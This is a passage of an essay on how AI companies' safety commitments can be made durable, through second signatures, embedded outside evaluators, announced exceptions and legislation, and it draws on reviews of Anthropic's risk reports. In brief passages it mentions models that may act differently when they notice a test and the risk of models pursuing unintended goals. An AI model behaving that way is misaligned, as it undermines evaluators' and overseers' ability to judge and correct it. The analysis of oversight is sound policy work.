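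An extra check makes sense here because rivals are the most likely pretext for continuing, and trustees who own no shares in the company should be better at spotting a pretext.

The earlier example of Northlight's test gives a rough idea of how much a second signature could be worth. If the leaders ignore 40 per cent of alarms, their discretion has an expected value of about −1.7. Suppose a second body must agree before they ignore an alarm, and it wrongly agrees 40 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, only 16 per cent of alarms are ignored, and the value rises to about 2.4. But if the second body hears the same briefing from the same people and agrees whenever the leaders want to ignore an alarm, the value stays at −1.7.

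Requiring a second signature also does some harm when the leaders are right. In the earlier example, they could recognise four false alarms in every hundred models, and going ahead with those four added 0.4. If the second body refused one of them, the company would lose 0.1, which is much less than it gains from having independent approvers.

It is harder to decide when the company needs the second signature. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, presumably including what counts as a major role. An executive who expected the trustees to refuse could argue that the model's risk was low in absolute terms, and would then need nobody else's approval. The trustees therefore need a way to check whether the risk really is low.

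### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like that of its employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Six people from METR began work in October. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions, and it aims for them to understand its systems as well as it does.

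Outsiders used to test models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was too late to catch problems such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Some models may also behave differently if they notice a test. Apollo is preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing seems right. If thieves might steal Northlight's weights, a panel that first sees the model just before release has missed most of the danger.

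METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating research. After further work, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR could not forbid anything, but its published reviews could make a weak argument embarrassing for Anthropic.

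The October review concerned misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

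For the November review, METR saw much more of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

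Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall pace rather than on its current models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before, Anthropic had judged, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. METR's review may not have prompted the announcement, because Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it might soon meet the threshold.

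Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version omits important evidence. If only the company's expected progress has crossed the threshold, Anthropic could argue that no existing model triggers the review.

The reviews suggest that Anthropic still knows the most, that METR now knows part of what Anthropic knows, and that the public knows much less than either. Someone who read only the public report in August would have overrated the monitoring. Readers of METR's November findings could not check the most important evidence and had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is still an improvement if METR has less reason to be biased. A leader who claims to understand the dangers better than the founders did must now persuade people who can look at the data.

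Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have close friends at those companies, as METR discloses. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence against this worry. But nobody can tell what it might have written without those ties.

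Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. This seems the stronger criticism. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications under the new terms, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. A psychiatrist who finds that a patient has capacity can stop doctors from enforcing a directive, whereas METR can only publish its opinion and hope that somebody acts on it.

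Companies also decide for themselves how much access to give. In September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

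If Northlight's leaders judged well, assessors would take up some staff time and create a small risk of leaks, but would give the directors a reason to believe the leaders. Assessors could expose a bad judgment but not prevent it. The founders could fix this by combining assessors with trustees, who may not sign until they have read the assessors' report, including the parts the public cannot see.

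### Exceptions that leaders must announce

Leaders may be allowed to set a commitment aside without anyone's permission, provided they publicly explain why. METR's 2023 escape clause, for cases where rivals were reckless, required a similar admission.

Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its framework from the same year, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It is hard for an outsider to tell how many developers would have to refuse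 before Google DeepMind could too.

Anthropic no longer has a general promise to pause, but it kept a duty to explain why it is continuing. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies continuing partly by its marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

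The condition for using an exception matters as much as the duty to announce it. OpenAI's clause requires that a rival has released a model, which anyone can see. Anthropic's clause in version 2.0 also applied when a rival was about to pass a danger threshold, which outsiders would have found very hard to check.

Like the penalty in Lohmann's model, a public admission discourages an override without forbidding it. Leaders with a good reason can act quickly and defend themselves later, but those with a bad reason may accept some embarrassment to keep their lead. One exception can also lead to another. If Northlight relaxes its safeguards because a reckless company has released a model, a third company may relax its own because Northlight did. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival would slow this process but not stop it.

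### Easier to tighten than to loosen

Northlight's founders could let the chief executive tighten the safety rules immediately but require the trustees' consent and 90 days' notice to loosen them. A mistaken pause is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release, so it makes sense to apply the stricter procedure to the change that could do more damage.

Anthropic uses the same amendment procedure to tighten its policy and to loosen it. Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, it tightened the policy by giving the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers, when previously it only had to consult the Trust about them. It also loosened the policy by promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, though there may be good security reasons for that change.

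The company treats its safety goals a little differently. It has promised to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because the company cannot meet it. But this is an aspiration, and nobody outside the company has to agree that it has a better reason for a change.

Under an unequal rule, somebody would have to decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped the pause and added public Risk Reports, and its leaders could have described the whole package as an improvement. Northlight's chief executive would surely describe a new virus test as an improvement too. The trustees would therefore need to approve any change that could let through a model the old rules would have stopped.

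The rule could also discourage leaders from tightening restrictions. A chief executive who wanted to try a stricter limit for six months might hold back for fear of never being able to remove it. The founders could avoid this by letting leaders add temporary restrictions that expire automatically.

Expiry dates are more dangerous for the main commitment. If a promise lapses after three years unless the leaders renew it, leaders who are tempted to abandon it only have to do nothing. Jefferson wanted old laws to expire because opponents might never manage to bring a repeal to a vote. At Northlight, the people who would benefit from repeal are in charge, so the founders worry that repeal will be too easy.

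Some parts of a promise go out of date faster than others. Northlight's virus test might be useless after two years, while its duty not to expose people to a dangerous virus would be just as important. The founders could require the company and an outside panel to agree on a new test every two years, with the old one staying in force until they do. Good leaders could then get a better test without renegotiating the rest of the promise. Bad leaders could stall, but they would benefit only if they expected the old test to be easier to pass.

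### Deciding now who will decide later

Setting a date for replacing a test works only if the founders know that the test is the part that will fail. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe considers agreements that people make before advanced AI arrives and want to last afterwards, and divides their difficulty into three parts. People may know the possible outcomes but not which will occur, like someone tossing a coin. They may not know which outcomes are possible, like someone about to roll a hidden die with an unknown number of sides. Or they may know what will happen but have little idea how to prepare, like someone who is certain to be sent to Uzbekistan but has never been there.

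A contract can give a separate instruction for heads and tails, but it can't list outcomes that nobody has imagined. O'Keefe therefore proposes that the parties agree now to obey certain decisions that somebody will make later with better knowledge, and set limits on those decisions in advance. The law already offers several ways to do this:

- One party can hold an option, which lets it accept an offer later on terms fixed now. A charity could hold the right to call for a six-month pause at Northlight and wait until 2028 to decide whether to use it.
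- The contract can set a loose standard, such as "best efforts", for a court to apply to circumstances the parties did not foresee.
- Some legal doctrines release people when conditions change drastically. O'Keefe mentions a business that had rented a neon sign before wartime restrictions on lighting made it useless.
- The parties can agree to renegotiate under certain conditions.
- They can give an expert, a standing dispute board or an arbitrator the authority to decide.

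A precise rule is little use if nobody can reliably tell whether its condition has been met. O'Keefe borrows an example from the legal scholar Richard Craswell, in which a buyer and a seller would ideally excuse the seller if her costs rose by more than 127 per cent, but a court may be unable to measure those costs reliably. An AI developer has the same problem if it sets an exact capability threshold and nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. A later judgement by experts who can consider all the evidence may then be better than the rule.

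But the founders cannot leave everything open. O'Keefe notes that a binding agreement has to be definite enough to establish what each party must do. Northlight's founders could ask a panel whether criminals could steal the weights, require the company to give the panel all the relevant evidence, and keep the pause in force if the panel can't tell. Experts in 2028 would answer using whatever methods existed by then.

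Requiring the panel's approval would stop leaders who judge badly, as long as they did not choose the panel or control what it saw. It would also make leaders who judge well spend time persuading the panel, and they might fail if it understood the models less well than they did. The panel could become too cautious, because its members might get the blame for approving a disaster but none for holding up a useful medicine. The founders might ask it to publish its reasons and name the evidence that would change its mind.

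O'Keefe's tools are meant to preserve what the original parties wanted. They let later decision-makers revise factual assumptions and methods much more readily than aims. That should satisfy a chief executive who has discovered a flaw in the virus test, but it will not satisfy one who cares less about an epidemic than the founders did.

### Laws that bind rivals too

Even if Northlight adopted all of these arrangements, a reckless competitor could carry on. A law would restrain every developer it covered, and no company could amend it alone. It would also weaken the most persuasive excuse for breaking a promise to pause, which is that competitors have not paused.

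Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, as well as the 60 to 90 day wait. He would also let the government block the public release, internal training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects people to disagree about how to use it, given how crude risk assessment still is. He sees many problems with it but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

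Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published that month, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would settle in advance:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
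- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law either. The three other proposals leave more room for later evidence because they mostly establish who will judge future models and how. Supporters of a ban could reply that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

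None of the three would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's position on this has been harder to follow. Its own draft bill, leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill. But in his November essay, Amodei argued that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees. He also supports Amodei's view that companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

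A regulator has the same disadvantage as Northlight's founders, because it usually knows less than the company. It may hold back leaders who are right, or approve a model because it did not know what to ask. Placing government evaluators inside the company would help. The law would also protect the public less well if the country changed its mind than if the company did, because a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary majority.

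American law does not restrain foreign developers either. Lifland thinks the slowdown he wants would last longer than American companies' lead over Chinese ones, so it would probably require an international agreement. A domestic law might be enough for a pause of a few months, like Northlight's.

The table compares the arrangements by what each would do at a company like Northlight.

| Arrangement | If successors judge well | If successors judge badly |
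|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait | They lose days or months and may learn something | Panic may pass, but steady pressure will outlast the wait |
| Second signature | They must persuade another body, which may wrongly refuse | It stops them if the other body is independent and hears about the decision |
| Embedded assessors | They gain credibility at a modest cost | The public may learn of the mistake, but the company can still go ahead |
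| Announced exception | They can act quickly and explain why | They pay in embarrassment, which may not deter them |
| Rules that are harder to loosen | They can add protection at once but must wait to remove it | They need consent to weaken the rules, unless they can pass a change off as neutral |
| Expiry date for the test | They get a better test without reopening the promise | They may stall if the old test suits them |
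| Later expert panel | They can win by showing their evidence | They cannot proceed unless they control the panel or its information |
| Legislation | They may lose time to a regulator that knows less | It can stop them and their domestic rivals, if the regulator notices in time |
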